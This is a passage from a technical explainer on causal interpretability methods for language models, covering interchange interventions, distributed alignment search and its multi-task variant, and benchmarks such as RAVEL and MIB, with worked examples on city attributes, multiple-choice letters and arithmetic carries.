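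In one test on verbs, about 17% of answers matched neither the source verb's value nor the base verb's. In this test, Huang and colleagues swapped the vector's principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. Under the Entity split, this gave the source verb's value 78.6% of the time and the base verb's value 4.0% of the time.

A full-vector swap made too late to change the answer would score better, at close to 50%. A low full-vector score is therefore a sign that the swap disrupts the model, and beating that score is a weaker achievement than beating 50%.

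### Pairs that test nothing

Paris and Berlin are both in Europe. If a test targets the continent, with Paris as the base and Berlin as the source, the expected answer is "Europe". The model gives that answer whether the swap works, does nothing, or transfers Berlin's entire vector. The pair can reveal a swap that breaks the model, but it can't show whether the subspace carries the continent.

The same pair is just as uninformative about whether intervening on another subspace leaves the continent unchanged. If the test targets the country, "Paris is in the continent of" should still produce "Europe", but it would do so even if the intervention had also carried over Berlin's continent. Whether a pair is informative depends on the attribute the prompt asks about, and Paris and Berlin are a good pair for prompts about the country because the answer should change from "France" to "Germany".

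Pairs with matching values raise the Cause score of a swap that does nothing from zero to the share of such pairs. This share is small for an attribute with many values. If cities were spread evenly over six continents, about one random pair in six would match, and an uneven spread would raise the share. For texture, which is either soft or hard, at least half of all random pairs match. The published definition of Cause does not exclude matching pairs. One remedy is to apply Geiger and colleagues' condition from 2021 and count only the pairs where the causal model's answer changes.

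A pair whose expected answer differs from the original one does test something, but it may still fail to distinguish two hypotheses that predict the same new answer. Adding numbers with x or y alone was one example. Mueller and colleagues faced the same problem when they designed *MIB*'s multiple-choice task.

### Position and letter in a multiple-choice question

The questions in this task are trivial because the prompt contains the answer. One prompt states that salmon meat is pink, asks what colour it is, and offers the options A (grey), B (black), C (white) and D (pink). The model should answer "D".

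Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that the model first finds the position of the right option, here the fourth, and then looks up the letter at that position. Their causal model therefore has one variable for the position and one for the letter. On ordinary prompts the two change together, so a test has to change one without the other.

There are three kinds of source prompt. One moves the right option, one replaces the letters with random ones, and one does both. The two variables then predict these answers to the base prompt, whose answer without a swap is "D":

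| Options in the source prompt | Position targeted | Letter targeted |
|---|---|---|
| A grey, B black, C pink, D white | C | C |
| E grey, Z black, F white, L pink | D | L |
| E grey, Z black, F pink, L white | C | F |

With the first source, "pink" is in third place and has the letter C. Copying the position makes the model pick the third option of the base prompt, which is also C, so the pair doesn't distinguish the two variables. With the second source, the position is still fourth, so swapping it should change nothing. Only the third source gives three different predictions: "D" if the swap has no effect, "C" if it transfers the position, and "F", which isn't an option in the base prompt, if it transfers the letter.

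*MIB* reports the average IIA over all three kinds of source, so a swap that fails to transfer the targeted attribute can still get some answers right. When the test targets the position, doing nothing scores 33% because it is correct only for the second source. Transferring the letter instead also scores 33% because it is correct only for the first. When the test targets the letter, doing nothing scores zero.

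Mueller and colleagues swapped the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and at the letter of the right option. They compared the full-vector swap with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace by gradient descent on swaps like these. The table gives IIA in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Model | Position, full vector | Position, DAS | Letter, full vector | Letter, DAS |
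|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 44 (77) | 77 (93) | 61 (100) | 95 (97) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46 (68) | 77 (91) | 77 (100) | 94 (100) |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 49 (99) | 78 (100) | 35 (99) | 86 (95) |

The perfect scores for the letter with the full vector are not evidence that the letter was isolated, because the model computes its answer from the last token's vector after the final layer, and copying that vector also copies the answer. The averages are more informative. For the position, the full-vector swap does only moderately better than the 33% expected from a useless swap, while DAS reaches 77% or 78% in all three models. In Gemma, DAS finds the position in the middle layers, first at the letter of the right option and then at the last token. It finds the letter at almost every layer.

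Qwen's results show that swapping a whole vector can sometimes pass such a test. At its best layer, the full-vector swap gets 99% for the position, so the last token or the option's letter must hold the position there in a form the model uses, without yet fixing the letter of the answer. The two variables are in different places, so they don't have to be separated within a single vector. A full-vector swap can't isolate one of a city's attributes this way if they are all present in the same vector at the same layer.

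This evidence is limited because the task has only 110 training questions and 50 in each of its two test sets. The letter result also involves a very large swap, since the subspace for the letter covers half of the residual stream, while the one for the position has 16 directions. However, results on a larger dataset of grade-school science questions, with 1,188 in each test set, support the same two-step account. DAS averaged 76% for the position and 88% for the letter in Gemma, and 74% and 88% in Llama.

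### How *MIB* balances its city pairs

For cities, *MIB* targets only country, continent and language. Mueller and colleagues first discard the cases that the model gets wrong. Llama answers 66.5% of the prompts correctly and Gemma 70.5%. They then choose the base prompts so that half ask about the targeted attribute and half ask about one of the other two. The swap should change the answer only when the prompt asks about the targeted attribute.

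With this balance, the ordinary IIA serves the same purpose as the Disentangle score. A swap that does nothing gets only the second half right, and a perfect full-vector swap gets only the first half right, so both score 50%. However, a single score doesn't show which half went wrong. An IIA of 75% could come from a subspace that always transfers the continent but disturbs the other attributes half the time, or from one that never disturbs them but transfers the continent only half the time. *RAVEL*'s separate scores for Cause and Isolation distinguish these cases.

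Half of the source prompts are questions about a different attribute from the base prompt's, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences. The Wikipedia sentences are the harder test because they are less likely to produce false positives. Mueller and colleagues note that a false positive can occur when the answer to a source question happens to match the answer to the base prompt.

Coincidences of this kind may have affected the results. If some pairs share a value, a swap that does nothing scores 50% plus half the share of matching pairs. At its best layer, the full-vector swap reached 62% for continent in both Gemma and Llama, compared with 53% to 57% for country and language. Two cities are far more likely to share a continent than a country, so matching pairs would produce this pattern, but Mueller and colleagues do not test this explanation.

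### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure the same two requirements separately, without relying on the model's answers. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, they study methods that use a probe to alter a property in a hidden vector, and they test the altered vector with separate "validation" probes. Completeness measures how fully the targeted property has taken on its intended value, and selectivity measures how little the other properties have changed.

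Their example is the sentence "the boy with the keys … the door", where BERT has to fill the gap with "locks" rather than "lock". The targeted property is the number of the subject, "boy", and the untargeted one is the number of the nearer noun, "keys". If the intervention is meant to make the subject plural, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For properties with two values, the general formulas are

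completeness = 1 − |probability of the intended value after the intervention − 1|

selectivity = 1 − (change in the probabilities of the untargeted property) / (largest possible change)

Suppose the probe's probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6. This is a drop of 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

Canby and colleagues combine the two measures into a reliability score, using the harmonic mean:

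reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

The harmonic mean is close to zero if either value is. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity and no completeness, so its reliability is 0, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. An intervention that changes everything also gets 0 instead of 0.5. For birth years, *RAVEL* reports 98.6% Isolation and 0.3% Cause, which have a harmonic mean of 0.6% and an ordinary average of 49.5%.

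The harmonic mean can make a method look better than the ordinary average does when each is compared with its score for doing nothing. In the 2024 version of the paper, INLP, which removes a property by deleting the directions that linear classifiers use to detect it, had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78 at BERT's last layer. The ordinary average is 0.56, barely above the 0.5 for doing nothing, while the harmonic mean is 0.46, well above its baseline of 0. A reader has to know the baseline in either case, and the two separate values are more informative than any average of them.

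Probes are useful here because BERT's answer can't show whether an intervention has altered the number of "keys", which has no bearing on the correct verb. *RAVEL* checks for unintended changes by asking a different question about the same city, but there may be no question that tests a grammatical property on its own. However, an intervention could produce the intended probe result without changing the model's behaviour. Canby and colleagues therefore also measured how much each intervention lowered BERT's accuracy on the verbs, and found that more reliable interventions generally had a larger effect.

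In ordinary text, the numbers of the two nouns are correlated, so a probe for the subject's number could partly rely on the nearer noun. To prevent this, the researchers trained the validation probes on sentences selected so that the two numbers were independent. They left the correlation in the data for the interventions because a researcher can't always remove it in practice.

The conclusions about particular methods changed between versions of the paper. In the 2024 version, linear interventions performed better in the last layers and non-linear ones performed better in the earlier layers. In the version published in December 2025, Canby, Davies and colleagues report that non-linear interventions are almost always more reliable. In both versions, every method showed a trade-off between completeness and selectivity. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures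 to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Its method, HDMI, achieved perfect completeness, but an older method had better selectivity on one set of grammatical tests.

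## Randomising untargeted variables when a subspace is trained

Researchers usually learn the directions of a subspace from examples of swaps, so what the subspace carries depends on those examples. If the continent and the language change together in every training pair, training can settle on a subspace that carries both, even if the model stores them separately. The obvious remedy is to vary the untargeted attributes at random.

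### Distributed alignment search

The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. Earlier work looked for a causal model's variables by trying one group of neurons after another. There are too many groups to try them all, and none works if the variable lies along a direction that mixes neurons, as in the small network with two inputs. DAS instead searches among directions by gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each adjustable number would affect the error, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error.

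The researcher chooses a variable in the causal model, a layer and a token in the network, and a number of directions, k. The k directions start out random, with length 1 and at right angles to one another, and they form the rows of the matrix R in the swap formula. Each training example is a base prompt, a source prompt and the answer that the causal model predicts after the swap, such as "Asia" for the continents of Paris and Tokyo. The network makes the swap along the k directions and gives every possible answer a probability. The loss for this example is

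loss = −ln(probability of the expected answer)

The loss is 0.51 when the network gives the expected answer a probability of 60%, and 0.01 when the probability is 99%. The loss therefore keeps falling after the answer has become correct, and training keeps adjusting the directions to make the network more confident.

Gradient descent changes only the directions, while the network's weights and the causal model stay frozen. The directions must remain perpendicular to each other and of length 1, so that a swap replaces values without stretching them.

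The original version of DAS learns a full rotation of the hidden vector and assigns the first k rotated coordinates to the variable. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the rotation matrix has almost 17 million entries. Huang and colleagues learn only the k directions that the swap uses, or about half a million numbers when k = 128. If the causal model has several variables, DAS can learn a separate subspace for each, with all the subspaces at right angles to one another. Grant and colleagues describe the ideal result as one subspace per variable and an extra one for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

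Gradient descent finds the directions in each subspace but doesn't determine how many to use. Geiger and colleagues tried several sizes on a network that receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and answers "true" if w = x and y = z are both true or both false. Their causal model has one variable for each equality. In a layer of 16 numbers, one direction per variable gave an IIA of 88%, two gave 97%, and eight, which filled the whole layer, gave 100%. The best alignment with whole neurons gave 73%.

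Later work sets the size of the subspace in different ways. *Boundless DAS*, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it along with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate has a learned mask value between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the source's value goes into the mixture. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the training at different sizes, keeps the best result and evaluates it on swaps held out from training.

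A larger subspace can hold more information about the targeted attribute, but also more about other attributes. Huang and colleagues found that adding dimensions generally makes a swap change the target more often and preserve the other attributes less often. They tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions and chose the size with the best Disentangle score on the development set. Isolation therefore influenced the size of their DAS subspaces, although the DAS loss doesn't measure it.

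### How the loss can favour the wrong direction

When DAS is used in this way to find a city's continent, every training prompt is about the continent. The loss doesn't measure changes to the language, so a swap that replaces all of Paris's attributes with Tokyo's can reach as low a loss as one that changes only the continent. A swap that also transfers some of the language information can even reach a lower loss.

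Suppose the hidden vector has two numbers, h = (c, l), where c is the continent and l is the language, each +1 or −1. The model stores them separately, so the correct swap copies only c. DAS has to learn one direction, (cos t, sin t), where t is its angle from the continent axis. In every training pair, both values are −1 in the base and +1 in the source.

The source minus the base is (2, 2), and its coordinate along the direction is 2(cos t + sin t). The swap adds the direction to the base vector that many times, which gives

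continent after the swap = −1 + 2 cos t (cos t + sin t) = cos 2t + sin 2t

language after the swap = −1 + 2 sin t (cos t + sin t) = sin 2t − cos 2t

The first two columns of results below come from these formulas. The last column gives the average continent value if the languages are random.

| Part swapped | Continent, if both always change | Language, if both always change | Average continent, if language is random |
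|---|---|---|---|
| Direction at 0° | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Direction at 22.5° | 1.41 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Direction at 45° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole vector | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 0 degrees, the swap changes the continent fully and leaves the language alone. But the continent value is highest at 22.5 degrees, at 1.41, where the language value is 0, halfway between the two languages. Swapping along the tilted direction includes some of the difference in language and adds part of it to the continent value.

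Suppose the later layers give the source's continent a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ), which rises with c. The loss is then 0.31 at 0 degrees and 0.22 at 22.5 degrees, so gradient descent would move away from the correct direction even if it started there. Accuracy on the same pairs would not reveal this, because the continent value is positive, and the answer therefore correct, at every angle between −22.5 and 67.5 degrees.

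Now let the language be +1 or −1 at random, independently in the base and the source, while the continent still changes from −1 to +1. The formula becomes

continent after the swap = cos 2t + ½(source language − base language) × sin 2t

The language term is as likely to be positive as negative, so the average continent value is cos 2t, which peaks at 0 degrees. At 22.5 degrees, the continent value is 1.41 when the language changes the same way as the continent, 0.71 when it doesn't change, and 0 when it changes the opposite way. The average loss there rises to 0.43, while at 0 degrees it is still 0.31, so tilting the direction no longer reduces the loss.

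If randomisation is only partial, so that the language value matches the continent value in 75% of prompts, the average continent value still peaks at about 13 degrees. Adding a few French-speaking cities outside Europe to a training set will therefore reduce the tilt without removing it.

Random values don't rule out a subspace that is too large. Swapping both numbers gives a continent value of exactly 1 whatever the languages are, so the loss is 0.31, the same as for the correct direction. The swap also replaces the language every time, but this doesn't affect the loss because no training prompt is about the language.

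Randomising untargeted variables can't fix overlapping encodings. Suppose the model forms its vector by adding c times (1, 0) for continent and l times (0.5, 0.87) for language. These encodings are unit vectors with an inner product of 0.5, so they overlap. A base with continent −1 and language +1 has the vector (−0.5, 0.87), and a source with the opposite values has (0.5, −0.87). Swapping along the continent direction copies the source's first number into the base and gives (0.5, 0.87). This is the model's vector for continent 0 and language +1, so the continent has moved only halfway from −1 to +1.

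As in the earlier Paris and Tokyo example, where the directions overlap, no single direction fully changes the continent without changing the language, so better training pairs can't produce one.

Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that carried more than the variable it was trained to isolate. They used DAS on a BERT model trained on a task from 2020, in which the answer depends on whether one word entails another and whether the sentence contains "not". At layer 9, they found a subspace for the entailment relation with an IIA of 100%. They then froze this subspace and ran DAS again inside it to look for the identity of one of the two words. They found that a part of it half the size encoded that word's identity, with an IIA of 97% to 98%.

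The subspace that seemed to represent the relation therefore represented the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. In the network for comparing equalities, the same check gave about 50%, no better than chance, so the subspace there seemed to hold the equality itself. The first round of DAS had given excellent scores in both cases, and only the second search revealed the difference.

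### Making the parts independent when measuring them

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, describe how the same correlation can spoil a measurement. For a concept such as grammatical number, which distinguishes "walks" from "walk", they divide the hidden vector into a concept subspace and the remainder orthogonal to it. If the subspace is correct, one might expect the remainder to contain no information about number.

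Their counterexample is an imaginary language model that produces "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time. One axis of its hidden space holds the number and the other holds the lemma, the verb's base form. Removing the number axis leaves the lemma, which still reveals the number because "go" is always singular and "walk" always plural. The remainder therefore contains all 0.88 bits of information about number. Reducing this to zero would require deleting the lemma too, so a method that minimises the information about number in the remainder will choose the wrong subspace.

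Guerner and colleagues solve this by drawing the two parts independently:

probability of a combined vector = probability of its concept part × probability of its remainder

They take the remainder of the model's vector in one context, add the concept part from another context chosen at random, and see which words the model predicts. They call the result a counterfactual distribution because it includes combinations that the model would not produce on its own. In the example, the lemma "walk" now also occurs with the singular, giving "walks". Every lemma is singular 70% of the time and plural 30% of the time, so knowing the lemma no longer helps to predict the number, and the remainder contains no information about the concept, as it should.

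This recombination is the swap formula with a randomly chosen source. Guerner and colleagues use it to define four properties of a good concept subspace:

- Erasure: the remainder contains no information about the concept.
- Encapsulation: the subspace contains all the information about the concept.
- Containment: the subspace contains nothing else about the next word.
- Stability: the remainder keeps everything else about the next word.

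Erasure and encapsulation concern the concept itself, and containment and stability concern what else a swap might disturb. Ideally, each score would be 1. For number in GPT-2 Large, a one-dimensional subspace scored 0.78 for erasure, 0.52 for encapsulation, 0.87 for containment and 1.00 for stability. Across all the concepts and models in the study, erasure averaged 0.64 and encapsulation 0.50, so the subspaces had about half of the concept information they should have.

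These scores correct for correlation only when the subspaces are evaluated. Guerner and colleagues found their subspaces by training LEACE, a method for removing a concept from hidden vectors, on vectors in which the concept and the remainder were still correlated. They can't tell whether the low scores come from those correlations or from the model encoding the concept non-linearly. For the concepts they took from restaurant reviews, such as opinions of the food or the noise, erasure was typically much better under the counterfactual distribution than under the ordinary one. This suggests that the method found the concept direction more accurately than the correlated data would imply.

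### Training on answers that must stay the same

In 2024 Huang and colleagues changed the loss itself. Their method, multi-task DAS (MDAS), adds prompts about the other attributes, where the expected answer is the one the model would give without a swap. For n attributes, its loss is

MDAS loss = loss on the targeted attribute + (sum of the losses on the untargeted attributes) / (n − 1)

Suppose the target is the continent, the base is Paris and the source is Tokyo. The first term is small if the swap makes the model answer "Asia". The second is small if the model still answers "France" for the country and "French" for the language after the swap, and its answers for latitude, longitude and timezone also stay the same. Gradient descent adjusts one set of directions to reduce the total of the two terms.

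In the two-number example, this works even if the continent and language always change together. At 22.5 degrees, the language value is 0, so the model gives the original language a probability of 50%. That adds 0.69 to the loss of 0.22, for a total of 0.91. At 0 degrees, each term is 0.31 and the total is 0.63. Swapping the whole vector gives 0.31 for the continent and 1.31 for the language. The correct direction now has the lowest loss, and a subspace that also carries the language has a much higher one.

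In MDAS, the examples whose answer must stay the same therefore discourage surplus directions in the subspace, but only for attributes covered by the training prompts. *RAVEL* has no prompts about a city's currency, for instance, so a subspace for the language could also carry the currency without increasing the loss. Randomising the untargeted values doesn't discourage surplus directions, but it removes the advantage of tilting the subspace towards those values. This applies to every attribute that varies independently, including ones the researcher hasn't thought of.

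The second safeguard also relies on varied values, since a prompt about the language can't reveal whether the intervention changed it when both cities have the same language. The training set therefore needs pairs in which the untargeted attributes differ, as well as prompts that ask about those attributes.

Dividing the untargeted attributes' losses by n − 1 means that, with six city attributes, each untargeted attribute has a fifth of the target's weight. If replacing the country always changes the language too, training can reduce the total loss even when the language loss rises by more than the country loss falls. MDAS separated attributes better than DAS overall, but minimising its loss doesn't require a subspace to leave every other attribute intact.

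Methods with the same name can have different safeguards. In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues use DAS with expected answers from a causal model that includes the question being asked. When a training prompt asks about an untargeted attribute, its label is therefore the original answer. Such prompts play the same role as in MDAS, without a separate term in the loss.

### Attributes that cities cannot separate

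In an artificial task, researchers can vary everything freely. The four objects in the equality task are random vectors, so Geiger and colleagues could choose examples where only the first pair matched, only the second, both or neither. Real cities come with their attributes already attached. Apart from the few countries that lie on two continents, no two cities share a country but differ in continent, which leaves one of the four combinations empty:

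| | Same continent | Different continent |
|---|---|---|
| Same country | Paris and Lyon | None |
| Different country | Paris and Madrid | Paris and Tokyo |

If the target is the country, Paris and Madrid are a useful pair because they are in different countries on the same continent. No such pair exists for the continent, because a source city on a different continent is also in a different country. If the base city is Paris, the source can be in Japan, India or Kenya, but not in France. Random sampling varies the source's country, but the country still changes whenever the continent does.

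A subspace that carries the country could therefore pass every training example for the continent. The model would place Paris in Japan, and it would answer "Asia" if later layers compute the continent from the country. BERT's subspace for word relations succeeded in the same way, because the two words determined their relation.

MDAS can still include the prompt "Paris is in the country of" and require the answer "France". If the model stores the continent separately, gradient descent may then find a subspace that carries only the continent. But if the model derives the continent from the country, the training examples require the answer "Asia" from a state that still encodes "France", and there may be no subspace that gives both answers. A high loss could therefore result from how the model works or from a failed search, and these pairs alone can't distinguish the two.

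Language is in principle easier to separate from continent, because some French-speaking cities are outside Europe and French isn't the main language in most European cities. Paris and Montréal, for example, share a language but are on different continents, while Paris and Madrid are both in Europe but have different languages. A researcher can give such pairs more weight in training until the two attributes vary almost independently, but a few unusual cities then have a large influence on the result.

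### The carry that was a tens digit

In 2025, Mueller and colleagues came across a misleading correlation when they tested whether a language model has a subspace for the carry in two-digit addition. In 57 + 66, for example, the units add up to 13, so one writes 3 and carries 1 to the tens. The carry variable in their causal model is 1 if the units add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise.

The first pairs used differed only in the carry. For the base 17 + 75 = 92, a suitable source is 11 + 71 = 82. Both sums have the same tens digits, 1 and 7, and both answers end in 2, but only the base has a carry. Replacing that carry with 0 should change the answer from 92 to 82. Keeping the rest of the problem fixed was sensible because it makes a swap less likely to have unintended effects.

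In Llama-3.1 8B, both DAS and the full-vector swap seemed to find the carry at the last token of the prompt, in the middle layers. But when the two addition problems have the same tens digits, the tens digit of the answer depends only on the carry, so a subspace that holds that digit would produce exactly the same results as one that holds the carry.

Random pairs separate the two explanations, as *MIB*'s own example of 17 + 25 and 30 + 47 shows:

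| Copied into the base | 17 + 75 = 92, from 11 + 71 = 82 | 17 + 25 = 42, from 30 + 47 = 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 | 42 |
| Carry | 82 | 32 |
| Tens digit of the answer | 82 | 72 |
| Whole answer | 82 | 77 |

In the first pair, copying the carry, the tens digit or the whole answer gives 82, but in the second, each gives a different number. When Mueller and colleagues tested the swaps on random pairs, they reported "a total failure". They conclude that the apparent carry was probably the tens digit of the answer.

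The benchmark now uses equal numbers of random pairs and pairs that differ only in the carry. A swap that does nothing is wrong on all of the carry pairs and right on about half of the random ones, where the two carries happen to be equal. It should therefore score about 25%. A swap that copies the whole answer is right on all of the carry pairs but almost none of the random ones, which gives about 50%. Against these baselines, the published scores are weak:

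| Model and method | IIA, average over layers (%) | IIA, best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, DAS | 54 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, full vector | 35 | 45 |
| Gemma-2 2B, DAS | 31 | 35 |
| Gemma-2 2B, full vector | 29 | 35 |

Mueller and colleagues consider Gemma's results no better than chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama. They suspect the models differ because Llama's tokenizer represents a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma's gives each digit its own token. Perhaps neither model has a carry variable, or perhaps the variable has a non-linear form that DAS can't find with perpendicular directions.

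The carry and the tens digit can vary independently, unlike a city's country and continent. Changing the tens digits of the two numbers changes the answer without affecting the carry, so the researchers could correct the mistake by using different pairs. A higher score or a larger test set would only have strengthened the wrong conclusion if they had kept to the original pairs.

### A carry test from November 2026

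Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry in a model that writes out its calculation step by step. The study compares stages in the training of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. Dalton applied DAS to the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and to the final model, after further training that included reinforcement learning.

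At the last token of the prompt, probes identified the carry entering a column 71% of the time in the earlier version and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Dalton then used Boundless DAS to test whether replacing the carry would change the answer.

The training pairs were four-digit sums with different carries entering the tens or hundreds column. Dalton matched them so that changing the carry should alter only one digit of the answer. For example, 2314 + 1523 = 3837 can be paired with 2318 + 1529 = 3847. Both answers have 7 in the units, but only the second sum carries 1 to the tens. Adding that carry to the first sum should change its answer to 3847.

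There were 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for choosing the best settings and 64 for the final test. Dalton tried four layers and two points in the written calculation, one just after the preceding column and one just before the column in question. The best place in both versions was layer 7, just before the column. The results on the 64 held-out pairs were poor:

| Result | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
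|---|---|---|
| Complete answer as expected | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Digit in question changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| Other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The first row corresponds to one correct answer out of 64 in the earlier version and eight in the final one. The subspaces filled about half of the model's 4,096 dimensions, so they were not too small. In the earlier version, the swap often changed digits that should have stayed the same but almost never produced the intended change.

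The matched pairs don't explain this failure. In the example above, the source's whole answer is the expected one, so a swap that copied the answer would have passed, as it would have in the first addition test. Correlations of this kind can make a method look better than it is, but they can't make a working carry swap fail. Dalton also copied complete hidden vectors for the eight tokens before the column's calculation, but this never produced the expected answer on 64 further pairs either.

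Olmo may still have a carry variable despite this result. Dalton notes that the carry could be spread over more tokens or layers, or have a non-linear form, and that the search may have failed to find a subspace that exists. The training set was also small for learning a rotation of 4,096 dimensions. By comparison, Mueller and colleagues used about 30,000 examples for their addition task.

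## Which attributes could be separated in language models

Researchers have isolated the attributes of cities more successfully than the carry in addition. The broadest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' 2024 comparison of methods for isolating attributes in Llama2-7B.

### The methods and their scores

For principal component analysis (PCA), Huang and colleagues kept the components that helped a linear classifier predict the attribute. An adversarial probe looks for directions whose removal leaves a linear classifier unable to predict the attribute. Neither method uses the results of swaps during training.

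The other four methods are trained on interchange interventions. Masking learns which individual entries of the vector to replace, while DAS learns which directions to replace. Both train only on prompts whose answer should change. Their multi-task versions, multi-task masking and MDAS, also train on prompts about the other attributes, where the answer should stay the same.

The table gives Disentangle scores in per cent, averaged over the five types of entity:

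| Method | New entities | New contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Full-vector swap | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Masking | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task masking | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Making no swap would score about 50%, so the adversarial probe and plain masking hardly improved on it. PCA did worse. Its score is close to that of the full-vector swap because swapping the components it selected replaces most of what distinguishes one entity's vector from another's. For most attributes, PCA scored best with the largest selection of components, and the selected components were mostly the leading ones.

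Learning directions instead of entries raised the score by 4.3 points on new entities and 7.5 on new contexts. The multi-task prompts raised the DAS scores by 3.6 and 8.3 points, respectively, and the masking scores by 1.5 and 4.1. Each score comes from a single run, so a difference of a point or two may be noise.

The averages conceal large differences between types of entity:

| Entity type | DAS, new entities | MDAS, new entities | DAS, new contexts | MDAS, new contexts |
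|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 62.1 | 73.4 | 58.0 | 70.6 |
| Nobel laureate | 55.5 | 60.8 | 46.5 | 69.2 |
| Verb | 51.8 | 49.5 | 53.9 | 53.8 |
| Physical object | 61.1 | 60.9 | 71.5 | 73.4 |
| Occupation | 51.8 | 56.0 | 56.6 | 60.9 |

More than half of MDAS's advantage on new entities comes from cities. On verbs, neither method did much better than no swap. Swapping the DAS subspace for the past tense produced the source verb's past tense 92.0% of the time on new verbs, but it replaced almost the whole verb, preserving the other attributes only 11.9% of the time. Swapping the MDAS subspace replaced almost nothing. It preserved the other attributes 88.4% of the time but changed the past tense only 1.2% of the time.

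A verb's inflected forms may not be separate attributes in the model. If the model forms "walked" and "walks" by applying rules to "walk", the vector only has to identify the verb, and a swap that changes one form will change the other. The third-person singular, as in "walks", shows the same pattern, with a Cause score of 85.8% under DAS and 2.5% under MDAS.

MDAS's success with laureates depended heavily on the attribute. For laureates it had not trained on, it changed the gender 78.0% of the time and the field of the prize 58.0% of the time, but the award year only 4.0% and the birth year 2.0%. A person's name often gives some indication of gender, but the model has to memorise each laureate's birth year, so a subspace trained on some laureates has little that carries over to others. MDAS did better on laureates it had trained on, but still changed the award year only 27.4% of the time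 and the birth year 12.3%.

### Larger subspaces and the price of isolation

A larger subspace tends to raise the Cause score and lower the Isolation score, and Huang and colleagues found that the size that best balanced the two depended on the method. The adversarial probe usually did best with 32 or 128 directions when its classifier was accurate. DAS and MDAS did better with 512 or 2,048 directions on most attributes, although MDAS could reach high scores with about 4% of the dimensions.

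The results for new cities, in per cent, show how the multi-task loss changed this compromise:

| Targeted attribute | DAS, Cause | DAS, Isolation | MDAS, Cause | MDAS, Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
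| Timezone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

MDAS had a higher Isolation score and a lower Cause score for every attribute. On average, Isolation rose by 38.5 points and Cause fell by 15.9. This gain in Isolation is too large to come from a weaker swap alone. A weaker swap mostly turns the source city's answers back into the base city's, so it should raise Isolation by about as much as it lowers Cause. MDAS had therefore found better subspaces, although swapping them worked less often.

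The country subspace from DAS changes the country in more than four cases out of five, compared with about two out of three for MDAS, but intervening on it comes close to replacing the whole city. Someone who wants to show that a vector contains the country might therefore prefer DAS, while showing that the country is separate from the language requires something like MDAS.

### Continent and timezone

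Huang and colleagues also break down the side effects of each swap by attribute. Under DAS, continent and timezone looked entangled with every other attribute, because swapping the subspace for any targeted attribute also tended to change these two. Swapping the continent subspace, for example, changed the timezone 62% of the time. Under MDAS, these side effects were small.

Part of the apparent entanglement between continent and timezone comes from the wording of the answers. Timezone names often begin with the continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai". A swap that changes only the continent can therefore make the model start its answer with "Asia" and appear to have changed the timezone. Huang and colleagues mention this overlap.

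Geography explains more of the entanglement, because a source city in a different country is often also on a different continent and in a different timezone. DAS has no training prompts that penalise a subspace for changing the continent and timezone along with the country. The large improvement under MDAS suggests that most of this entanglement was spurious, since the model's vectors were the same and only the subspace training differed.

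The scores also put an upper limit on the remaining entanglement. An Isolation score of 92.1% across five untargeted attributes means that their failure rates add up to 39.5%. Even if every failure concerned the timezone, interventions on the MDAS continent subspace would have left at least 60% of timezone answers intact. The same limit applies to the country, which is more surprising because the training pairs could hardly ever vary the continent without also varying the country. The interventions still changed the continent 69.2% of the time.

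This is evidence against the idea that Llama2-7B always derives the continent from the country after layer 16, where the swap took place. If it did, changing the continent while keeping the country would be very difficult. The result also shows that attributes can be separated even when some combinations of them are missing from the data.

### Country with language, latitude with longitude

Country and language remained entangled under all five supervised methods (the adversarial probe, both kinds of masking, DAS and MDAS), as did latitude and longitude. Intervening on the subspace for one attribute in a pair also changed the other. Huang and colleagues describe these side effects as "seemingly unavoidable". Language and continent could be separated.

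A lack of suitable cities may contribute to the difficulty of separating country from language, but it is not enough to explain it. To learn the difference, a method needs cities that share one attribute but not the other. Many pairs, such as Madrid and Buenos Aires, share a language but are in different countries. Pairs like Montréal and Toronto, which are in the same country but have different main languages, are much rarer. When the language is the target, the source city is therefore nearly always in another country too. However, the shortage is even worse for continent and country, and MDAS could still separate the continent.

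It explains even less about latitude and longitude. Madrid, New York and Beijing are all near 40 degrees north but thousands of kilometres apart, so the data contain many cities that share one coordinate but not the other.

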